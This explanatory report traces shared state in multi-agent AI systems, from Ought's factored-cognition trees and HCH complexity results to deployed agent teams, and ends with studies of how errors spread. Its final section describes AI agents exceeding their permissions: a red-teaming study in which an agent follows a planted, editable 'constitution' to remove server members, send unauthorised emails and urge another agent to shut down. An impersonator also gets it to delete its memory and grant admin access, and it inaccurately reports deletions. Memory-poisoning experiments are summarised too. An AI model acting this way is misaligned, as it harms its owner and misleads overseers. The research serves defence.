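A new worker at a node can therefore find that something has changed since the previous one left, without a message explaining why. This is shared state, but the system lets a change move only between a parent and its child, one step at a time, and marks each node the change reaches. The two siblings with a register had no such mark to warn them.

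Someone must also decide which workspace to open next, and the workers cannot because each sees only one. Ought thought that looping through all the workspaces might be enough in theory. By December 2018, it was considering having the tree itself decide by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" To answer well, nodes would need information about work throughout the tree.

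### Looking at the whole tree

Reflection provides that information directly. Ought proposed it as a remedy for failures that no single node could notice. The reflection command turns the whole tree of workspaces into data and returns a pointer to it. A node can then start sub-questions about the computation itself, such as how much of the budget each kind of operation used, or whether any node searched more than a million possibilities.

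If the data include the node's ancestors, the node can also find out why it was asked its question. In Ought's example, a node needs to choose a unit of measurement. Without reflection it would have to ask its parent, but with it the node can ask which unit would be most useful in its present context. Its children then examine the workspaces above it and return the answer "m²".

This extension lets a node see more of the tree beyond its own part than any other extension does. The node can read what its parent and grandparent are doing, even though neither passed it that information. The same question can also get different answers in different places, unlike in the plain tree. The node cannot change what it reads, but anyone replaying it needs a copy of the tree as it stood when the node read it.

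Access to the tree may not be enough to understand it, because a node can still view only a small part at a time. Many nodes would have to work out together what a huge computation is doing. Ought saw a possible circularity. If the tree could reason well about large computations, it could repair its own weaknesses, but it may have to overcome those weaknesses before it can reason that well.

Meta-execution, which Christiano hoped would improve security, gives each node less information. A worker in the designs above reads a workspace and chooses an action, whereas meta-execution leaves that choice to another tree. That tree starts from the question "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 points to a description of the workspace. The description is split into pieces behind pointers, like the earlier sentence about solitaire.

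Each node works on a few of these pieces, and the nodes together choose the action that a single worker would otherwise choose. Ought writes *M*ᴴ for a tree whose actions come from the worker *H*, and describes the change as replacing *H* with *M*ᴴ itself. A person still makes every basic decision, but it may be about how to examine a sentence that the person never reads.

### Contact with the outside world

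The tree described so far receives one question and returns one answer, but many tasks need contact with the outside world along the way. Ought thought that nodes could consult Google or Wikipedia freely as long as the information changed slowly relative to the length of the task. A lookup would then behave like a fixed function, returning the same output for the same input.

A conversation with a user is different because each message changes what should come next, and so is a computer that keeps its state from one worker to the next. Ought ruled out giving every node direct access to such systems because the nodes' actions would interfere with each other. Versioned copies don't help with a conversation, because nobody can return the user to their state before a message.

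Its first suggestion was a pointer that works only once. Suppose that &1 leads to an airline's booking system.

1. The top node holds &1 and passes it to a child. Nobody can copy the pointer, so the top node loses access.
2. The child asks how many seats are left. This uses up &1. The system replies that there is one seat and returns a new pointer, &2.
3. The child books the seat through &2 and receives &3.
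4. The child replies to the top node and gives it &3, which the top node can pass to a second child.

Only one node at a time can act on the booking system, so two children can never both see the last seat and try to book it. The path of the pointer also records the order of their actions. The drawback is that nodes cannot use the system in parallel.

However, the pointer does not stop information from passing between the children, because the second child will find the flight full even if the top node passes nothing on. It also cannot rule out changes from outside the tree, since another customer could have taken the seat between steps 2 and 3.

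Ought also proposed isolating the nodes from the outside world. The top-level question would include a pointer to everything the system had observed so far. The tree would output one message or action, the surrounding program would carry it out, and a new run would begin with the result added to the observations. The observations would not change during a run, so every node would remain replayable. Rerunning the whole tree after each message would take a lot of computation, but with persistent workspaces the system could redo only the parts that depended on the new observation.

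### What pointers add to a tree's power

Complexity theory offers one way to measure what these extensions gain. It classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the length *n* of the input grows. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time;
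- PSPACE, which it can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes;
- EXP, which it can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial;
- R, which it can solve at all, given unlimited time and memory.

Suppose a message-only tree is *d* levels deep, each workspace holds at most *w* characters, and *d*, *w* and the time each node takes are all polynomial. One computer can evaluate the tree depth-first, finishing each branch before it starts the next. It runs the top node until that node sends a sub-question, then saves the node's workspace and runs the child the same way. When the child returns its reply, the computer copies it into the parent's workspace and erases the child's workspace.

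At any moment, memory holds only the workspaces on the path from the top node to the current one, which total at most *d* × *w* characters. A tree with ten sub-questions per node and 100 levels has more than 10⁹⁹ nodes, but if each workspace holds up to 1,000 characters, the computer needs room for only about 100,000 characters. Such a tree can therefore solve only problems in PSPACE.

It can also solve all of them. Consider a two-player game that ends after a polynomial number of moves. To decide whether the player to move can force a win, a node asks the same question about each position that could follow, so the tree has one level per move. For some of these games, the question is as hard as any in PSPACE.

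HCH has no depth limit, so it may be able to do more. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, assumed a perfectly trained model and a human who can solve exactly the problems in P. He says a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if the human has some strategy that makes the model's answers correct for every problem in that class.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. His proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each node receives the machine's complete state, carries out one step and sends the new state to the next node. The whole tape must fit in every question, so the proof covers only machines that use polynomial memory.

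That result is out of date. In July 2020, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger found a strategy that never writes out the tape. To work out the machine's state after step *i* and the symbol it is reading, or the symbol *j* places away, a node asks a few questions about step *i* − 1. This works even for exponentially many steps, because a step's number has only polynomially many digits. The chain of questions may be exponentially deep, so the memory limit for shallower trees does not apply.

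Hubinger's results are lower bounds, but this one cannot be raised if every question stays within a fixed polynomial length. There are only exponentially many such questions, and a computer could tabulate all their answers in exponential time, as long as no question depends on itself.

With pointers, the class becomes R. In Hubinger's proof for strong HCH, the tape is stored as two linked lists, accessed through pointers, that run left and right from the machine's current position. A node opens only the nearest cells, carries out one step and passes on pointers to the new lists. The tape can now be any length, and the machine only has to stop eventually.

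| Design | What must stay polynomial | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Message-only tree of limited depth | Depth, messages and work per node | Exactly PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | Messages and work per node | At least EXP |
| Strong HCH | What each node reads and does | R |

Strong HCH can do all this without changing any data in place, because a node can write a symbol by making a new cell and linking it to the old list. Mutable files or notes therefore could not help an ideal tree solve any more computable problems. Their advantages must be of other kinds, such as speed, cost or convenience.

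These proofs are a long way from a usable system. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the perfect models the proofs describe, and safety arguments about perfect models may not apply to real ones. Someone who replied accepted the main point but saw it as a reason to look for guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

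Christiano was once asked about a tree with realistic limits of ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think. In a comment under *Humans Consulting HCH*, he guessed that such a tree could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to the discovery of general relativity, at least if it had pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The tree would use about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. The questioner doubted the guess because one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

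### Ten minutes each

Ought tested the simplest extension, leaving notes for a successor, with human players. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the experiment, which ran from September to November 2018 and was based on an idea by Buck Shlegeris. Programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematical insight and code. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes, a new player took over the shared notes document and code editor, and the relay continued until someone found the correct answer, which the website could check.

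The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Ought's December update gives slightly different figures, with 98 sign-ups, 281 turns and about 47 hours. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged about 70 minutes per problem, so many may have stopped before a lone player would have finished.

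The longest relay, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and took almost seven hours of work. One line of code wrongly set the first digit of the number to "False" in a bitmask (a row of true-or-false values), and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. Ten minutes was not enough time to find it in a large program. On another problem, 13 turns produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million. Players solved a third problem in three quick turns.

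Goldhaber and Evans had not rigorously compared relay with people working alone, so they concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. The players also varied in skill, and Ought noted that some could not have solved the problems under any arrangement. Goldhaber later said that the experiment was not very informative about factored cognition, because he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

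Dividing work without shared notes was slow too. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, its software for tree-structured work. Groups of 7 to 10 people mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and in most sessions each person had about 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours. Ought concluded that rushing people made the task harder than necessary, and became more optimistic about limiting the text that could enter or leave a workspace, for example to 400 characters.

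Unlike Mosaic participants, relay players could see the whole problem and everything their predecessors had written, but they did not always have time to use it. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Players began labeling their notes so others could skip parts, and some spent their turns tidying up. Ought found that groups did better when members made small contributions and prepared the next person's turn than when each tried to get as far as possible.

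The same player made the most progress when the notes included a next step that could be done on its own. One problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. So the most useful thing in the shared notes closely resembled a sub-question in a message-only tree.

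## How do deployed agent teams share files and memory, and why?

Companies that run teams of agents let them share files and memory mostly because a context window holds a limited amount of text, findings lose detail each time another agent summarises them, and many agents have to change the same set of files when they work on a large program. How much the agents share depends on the task. Agents in Anthropic's Research system look up separate questions and share very little, while agents that write software together share almost everything they produce.

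### One question in the Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system handles such requests in five steps.

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to an external memory. The system cuts off the lead's context once it passes 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the lead could otherwise lose the plan partway through.
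2. The lead creates subagents. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context window, judges what it finds, searches again and returns its findings.
4. The lead combines the findings and decides whether it needs more subagents.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find the source of each claim.

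The team found the board members. A single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed.

The lead agent saves the plan for its own later use, so the plan works like the private scratchpad that Ought gave each workspace rather than like shared state. The message-only formula therefore still holds. The subagents in this version could not coordinate with each other, and the lead could not redirect them while they worked.

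Isolation caused duplicated work. When the lead's instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others looked into supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by teaching the lead to write more detailed instructions rather than letting the subagents read each other's notes. The same fix is possible in a message-only tree.

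Agent teams use files to pass on long results. If a subagent sends the lead a list of several hundred directors, the lead has to copy every name into its own text and may drop or change some. Anthropic compares this to a "game of telephone" and recommends that subagents save reports, code and charts in an external system and send the lead only a reference. If nobody changes the file afterwards, a reviewer can treat its contents as part of the subagent's reply, but the lead may pass on work it has never read.

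Anthropic reported that in an internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. It gave only this relative gain, not the scores. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of using more tokens. A single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

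One of Anthropic's experiments passed information between unconnected runs. An agent tried a faulty tool dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description to warn about the faults it had found. Later agents that read the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. The description was in effect a memory, since it carried what the first agent had learned to every later run that used the tool.

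In the same post, Anthropic warned that teams were a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on each other, such as most coding.

### Sixteen agents and one repository

Eight months later, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, tried a large coding task with a team anyway. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no orchestrator and could not send messages. They had only a shared repository managed by git, a version control system that records changes to files and helps merge changes from different authors.

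Each agent worked on its own copy of the repository and claimed tasks as follows.

1. The agent chose a task and created a small text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`. The file served as a lock.
2. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted one claim and the other agent had to choose again.
3. The agent did the work, merged in whatever the others had changed meanwhile, uploaded the result and deleted the lock.
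4. The harness started a new session with an empty context window, which chose the next task.

Agents started each new session with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told them to keep detailed instructions and progress files and to update them often. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a running list of failed approaches. These are notes for a successor, as in Ought's relay experiment, but the agents also had feedback that the relay players mostly lacked. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback that showed an agent whether its code worked.

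The arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because this was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one.

Carlini's solution was a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the test could narrow it down further. Agents with different selections found different bugs. This better division of the work let the agents make progress again without any new way to communicate.

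The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux for three processor families and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its output ran less efficiently than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who has led major compiler projects, called the compiler "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini showed that a repository can be enough to coordinate a team, but he did not run the same project with a single agent or with an orchestrator, so his work does not show whether a repository is the best way.

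### Cursor's coordination file

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had started with a similar idea and abandoned it. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes its first team as equal agents sharing one file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

Cursor's agents held the lock on the shared file for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and others edited the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then removed the lock and let any agent read the file, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still had nobody in charge. They avoided difficult tasks and made small,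 safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

Carlini's locks may have worked better because each covered a single task. An agent that failed to delete its lock blocked only that task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. The two teams also used different models and worked on different projects, so this is only a partial explanation.

Cursor moved to a hierarchy. In the version Lin described in February in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker carries out a single task on its own copy of the repository. Workers have no information about the larger system and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task one report covering the work done and any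 concerns, findings or departures from the instructions.

This is very close in design to a message-only tree, except that each worker's copy of the repository includes earlier workers' additions. A worker can therefore learn about their decisions from the code even if its planner never mentioned them.

Cursor used this approach to build a web browser. Hundreds of workers ran at a time for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (recorded sets of changes) an hour. Cursor had tried requiring every commit to be free of errors, but one small mistake could then halt everything while many agents rushed to fix it, so it chose to accept a low, steady rate of errors. It also dropped an agent that checked and combined everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

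Lin did not give a price for the browser. Fortune (2026) described such systems as buggy, incomplete, expensive and not ready for production. Cursor never meant the browser for outside use, and Lin later conceded that it was far from polished.

### Putting some sharing back

By July 2026 Cursor had added new kinds of sharing to its hierarchy. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reported an experiment in which agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet or the original code. Three of the changes to the hierarchy let information reach agents without going through their planners.

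- Design documents. Two planners with different ideas of the design could keep changing the same files back and forth. Agents now record their decisions in shared documents, and any code that relies on a decision carries a reference to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them.
- The Field Guide. The agents maintain a folder of advice, and the system inserts its main page into every new agent's context window. The only rule is a limit on length. Since the models do not learn during the project, the guide is a place to record surprises that would otherwise catch the next agent too. Lin compares this way of passing on knowledge to ants and termites, which coordinate by changing their surroundings.
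- Explained breakage. An agent that thinks the core code needs to change may change it, even outside its own task, and leave a comment with its reasons. Other code that relied on the old version then fails to compile. The agents working on that code follow the error to the comment and adapt.

In the last case, one agent has given instructions to others without knowing who they are or how many there are.

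Cursor ran its old and new systems with four combinations of models and graded them on a public collection of millions of database queries, which the agents did not know about. After four hours the new system passed 73 to 85 per cent of the queries, compared with 11 to 77 per cent for the old one. The new system eventually reached 100 per cent with every combination. Its runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, and the cheapest run used an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for the work.

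The two systems differed most clearly in the runs with Grok 4.5. In two hours the old system made 68,000 commits, about 70 times as many as the new one, and had over 70,000 conflicts between edits before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Its agents settled on nine packages for the database, while the old system's agents had split it into 54, including three for SQL, the database query language.

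However, Cursor had also built its own version control system, introduced a neutral agent to resolve conflicting edits, added several kinds of review, and rewritten the planners' prompts to stop them from unknowingly building the same component twice. The results therefore support the new system as a whole and don't show how much the shared documents contributed. Lin calls the Field Guide an early experiment.

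### What users can buy

Some of these arrangements are now ordinary product features. Claude Code's agent teams are the closest to Carlini's experiment, though they have a lead agent. Teammates share a task list and exchange messages, as Osmani explains in *Claude Code Swarms*. According to Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a vendor's guide, teammates load the project's standing instructions but do not inherit the lead's conversation, and file locks stop two of them from claiming the same task.

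Agents can coordinate through the task list without messaging each other. Suppose that "write the login tests" depends on "build the login page". When the agent building the page marks its task complete, the list unblocks the tests and another teammate can start on them. Anthropic recommends teams for work in which agents need to share findings and challenge each other, and subagents for focused jobs that only need a report at the end. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still describes teams as experimental and off by default, and warns of problems with resuming sessions and coordinating tasks.

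Claude Code lets a subagent keep the directory of notes described earlier as its memory, and Anthropic's hosted service lets agents work in a common filesystem. Cursor's cloud agents are more isolated. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026) says each has its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and returns changes that are ready to merge. By May 2026 these agents produced more than 30 per cent of the changes merged inside Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that developers can also run fleets of agents in Cursor 3.

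Large teams were still unusual not long ago. The Decoder cites a late-2025 study in which 68 per cent of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. Longer runs have probably become more common since.

The table shows how the four channels of shared state work in these systems.

| Channel | Who writes | Who reads | Does the parent see it? | Does it survive the run? | Nearest theoretical extension |
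|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared filesystem, such as Carlini's repository | Any agent with access | Any agent with access, including later ones | Only if it opens the file or receives a report | Yes, unless someone deletes it | Pointers to versioned copies in git; an overwritten register in a plain folder |
| Scratchpad, such as Cursor's design documents or Claude Code's task list | Planners or teammates | The rest of the team | Yes, if it checks the same notes | Usually, because the notes are files | Notes for a successor, opened to the whole team |
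| Persistent memory, such as the Field Guide or a rewritten tool description | An agent that has learned something | Later agents, often automatically | Not unless it looks | Yes, by design | Notes for a successor, carried into new tasks |
| Side effects, such as a booked seat | Any agent whose tools act on the outside world | Anyone who uses the affected system | Only if the child reports it or the parent checks | Yes, and it may be impossible to undo | A pointer that works only once |

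Git comes closest to what Ought and Christiano wanted because it keeps every old version, but agents still have to choose which version is current. In Carlini's project, each agent did this by merging its own work, and in Cursor's latest system, a neutral agent resolves conflicting edits.

The systems here rarely use side effects deliberately. Anthropic treats research as a read-only task, and Carlini's agents had no internet access. Agents can still affect each other by accident. When hundreds of Cursor's agents compiled code on one machine, they overloaded its disk and slowed each other down.

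### A large input that only one node holds

A system can keep text outside a model's context window without sharing it among agents. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the user's entire prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model, called the root, sees only the prompt's length, a short extract from the beginning and an explanation of how to reach the rest. It then writes code to work with the prompt.

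Suppose the prompt contains several thousand questions, and the user wants to know how many are about a place. The root could proceed like this.

1. It prints a few lines to see how the list is laid out.
2. It writes a loop that cuts the list into pieces and calls a model on each piece, asking which questions are about places.
3. The code stores the answers in a new variable.
4. The code counts them and puts the total in a variable called `Final`, which ends the run.

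After each step, the root sees only a short extract of what its code printed, so its context window fills slowly. An ordinary orchestrator has to write out each assignment, but the root can write a loop in a few lines of code that makes thousands of calls or compares every pair of items in a list.

Each call takes text and returns text. If the called model is also recursive, it gets a new environment containing only its own prompt. The variables therefore belong to a single node, like a workspace containing pointers, and the message-only formula still holds.

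*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses the same design and lets the root see up to 20,000 characters of output from each block of code, so the designer can choose how much the root reads. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a simpler related design, in which everything a context generates must be either a call to another context or a returned answer.

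Zhang and colleagues tested their system on four kinds of long input. The table shows its scores out of 100, with GPT-5 as the main model.

| Method | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
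| Recursive model, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the research task because the documents ran to at least six million tokens and its context window held 272,000. OpenCode also scored zero when the documents were in its prompt, but it scored 94 when they were in a file, so most of the gain on that task came from keeping the input outside the context window. Sub-calls made a bigger difference when the answer depended on nearly every pair of items in the input.

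The comparison with summarising is a little unfair, because a much smaller model wrote the summaries to save money. Adding more levels of sub-calls did not always help. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the score on questions about code fell from 66 without sub-calls to 44 with up to three levels. Qwen3-Coder often made mistakes in its code, and in the deeper versions the sub-calls made such mistakes too.

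### A million steps with almost no context

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each agent as little information as possible. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

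MAKER used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. Each agent received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. The agents shared no notes and had no record of moves before the previous one.

A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong, which is roughly what the researchers measured, has effectively no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. MAKER therefore asked several agents for each move and kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Let *p* be the chance that a single agent is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The chance of getting all *s* moves right is then

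*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With *p* = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives about 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that agents make mistakes independently. To get closer to this, MAKER discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. Isolation helps because each agent answers the same question without seeing the other votes. If the agents had shared a notes file, an early mistake could have influenced later votes.

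Four features of the puzzle made such small contexts possible.

- The researchers already had a strategy and put it in every prompt, so the agents only had to follow a plan.
- The position of 20 disks, together with the previous move, contains everything about the past that an agent needs.
- The researchers could define each step in advance, and the steps were small enough that the right answer was also the most likely one.
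- The strategy allows only one correct move at a time. Votes could therefore match exactly, and the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a computer program could solve the puzzle directly. They chose the puzzle to study how reliably models carry out long tasks.

Software projects have few of these features. A list of 20 positions can't summarize a half-finished compiler, and two agents can write different functions that are both correct. Carlini's comparison with GCC partly made up for this by dividing the kernel into smaller problems and showing whether the compiler could handle each one. His agents could then work on separate bugs again.

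## How do errors, hostile text and conflicting actions spread through shared state?

In a message-only tree, a mistake spreads only if someone passes it on. If one of the 10,000 thinkers at the bottom of Ought's imagined tree gives a wrong answer, it reaches that thinker's parent, and it goes further only if the parent uses it in a reply or another question. If the thinker instead writes the mistake in notes that every node can read, it may reach any of the other 10,100 directly. (Reusing recorded answers carries a milder version of this risk, because a recorded mistake reaches every node with an identical workspace.)

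### A note that was true when an agent wrote it

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an example with no attacker and no lie. An agent answers several people's questions about hospital records and keeps its past work in a shared memory.

1. One user asks the agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2.
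2. The agent stores a record of the question, the background knowledge it used and its solution.
3. Another user later asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year. The correct answer is 0.
4. The agent searches its memory and finds the earlier record, because the two questions are so alike.
5. It applies the 12-month rule and answers 2, without mentioning that the rule came from somebody else.

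The rule was stored without any note that it was one person's preference, so the second user got a plausible number and had no reason to doubt it.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues wrote three kinds of convention, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Some defined a term, some set a rule for processing data, such as rounding costs, and some set a way of working, such as counting each patient only once. They put each convention into the shared state and then gave the agent related tasks that it had completed correctly without the convention. The table shows how often the convention changed the agent's output, in per cent.

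| Shared state | Meaning of a term | Data rule | Way of working | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of hospital queries (MIMIC-III data) | 59.3 | 68.9 | 44.4 | 59.6 |
| Memory of hospital queries (eICU data) | 88.9 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| Message history of a Slack workspace | 83.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

These figures show that an agent often applies a stored rule when it finds one that looks relevant. They are not estimates of how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conventions that would clash with the later tasks and tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Stripping local conventions from the text before storing it cut the Slack figure from 57 to 6 per cent. The eICU figure fell only from 71 to 33 per cent, and Yang and colleagues warn that cleaning text is not enough when the memory also holds code.

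Limiting message length does not prevent this kind of error. Ought considered letting only about 400 characters into or out of a workspace, but an agent with shared memory would still get the rule from that memory. Extending the limit to notes would hardly help, since "last year means the past 12 months" is only 34 characters. The sentence is also simple by Christiano's measure, and it is not an attack in his sense, because an agent that misapplies the rule is still trying to help.

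### How a false note comes to look established

*No Attacker Needed* deals with rules that were valid in some context, whereas *MemDoctor* (2026) traces wrong values that the researchers planted in the memory of one mid-sized model. These values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over the control. Four in five of them were still in memory at the end of the dialogue, and 97 per cent of the wrong answers cited the corrupted record.

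The model was also bad at finding the cause. Without feedback, it found no error in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the step in which it had written the answer, because the record seemed to support the answer. The answer did follow from the record, so a reviewer who checked only that step would also find no mistake.

A note can lose its source when an agent shortens it. For example, an agent might save a claim from a forum post that a software library is unsafe, and a later summary might keep the claim but omit the forum. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where summarising changes stored text that an agent later reuses.

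Repetition can then make the claim look better supported than it is. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out that five agents reporting the same thing may have discovered it independently or may all have copied one outdated note. In a message-only tree, five nodes that answer the same question separately cannot have copied each other, though a shared weakness in the model can still mislead them all. Agreement is much weaker evidence once the nodes share notes. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested agreement, consistency and the authority of the source as grounds for letting a claim into memory. Each of the three let some falsehoods through to a later agent's answer.

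*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* studied 20 models and found that all of them were vulnerable to contamination, but that they corrected false facts that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Training doesn't teach a model one hospital's conventions or the contents of one project's database, which are the kinds of facts agents most need to write down.

An agent's memory can lead it to give a wrong answer even when it recognises the right one. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had led it to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling. When a simple arithmetic problem mentioned a Tuesday, the agent recognised that the answer was 61 but still doubled it to 122.

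A second source of information helps agents detect false reports, at least with newer models, but an agent that finds a single note in memory has nothing to compare it with. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent chose routes using overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could catch the liar by comparing the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

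### Two weeks with six agents

The errors described so far were accidents or came from planted test data. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks deliberately trying to make six agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, email, a shell for running commands, and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six could edit any file in their workspace, including those containing their own instructions. The study aimed to show that certain failures were possible and did not estimate how common they were.

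In the case closest to the theory, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave unusually. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, it tried to persuade another agent to shut down. It also removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

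The link pointed to data that someone else could change, which Ought and Christiano had wanted to avoid. Ash agreed to harmless rules, but the rules behind the link then changed without any change to its memory file. A reviewer with a copy of that file would have the link but not the text that Ash read on a given day. That one line in memory also let the researcher send Ash as much new text as they liked.

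Another attack worked because information did not carry over between channels. A researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where it had already spoken with the researcher, because the account's ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation or its suspicions, and Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, and gave the researcher administrative access. The new channel removed a reason for caution, much as narrow assignments removed ethical concerns in the simulated consultancy.

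Two other agents, Doug and Mira, show the benefit of sharing such warnings through a channel that can also spread false claims. Someone who did not own either agent asked both to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both posted summaries of their day in a common channel, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira decided to refuse similar requests in future.

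Removing information from an agent also proved harder than adding it. After a complaint about privacy, Ash deleted several researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone. But the conversation had not ended, so the names were still in its context window, and another researcher soon noticed. *MemSecBench* (2026) treats corrections that fail to take effect as a separate type of memory failure. Its other types include rules that agents apply outside their proper scope and untrusted notes they treat as authoritative.

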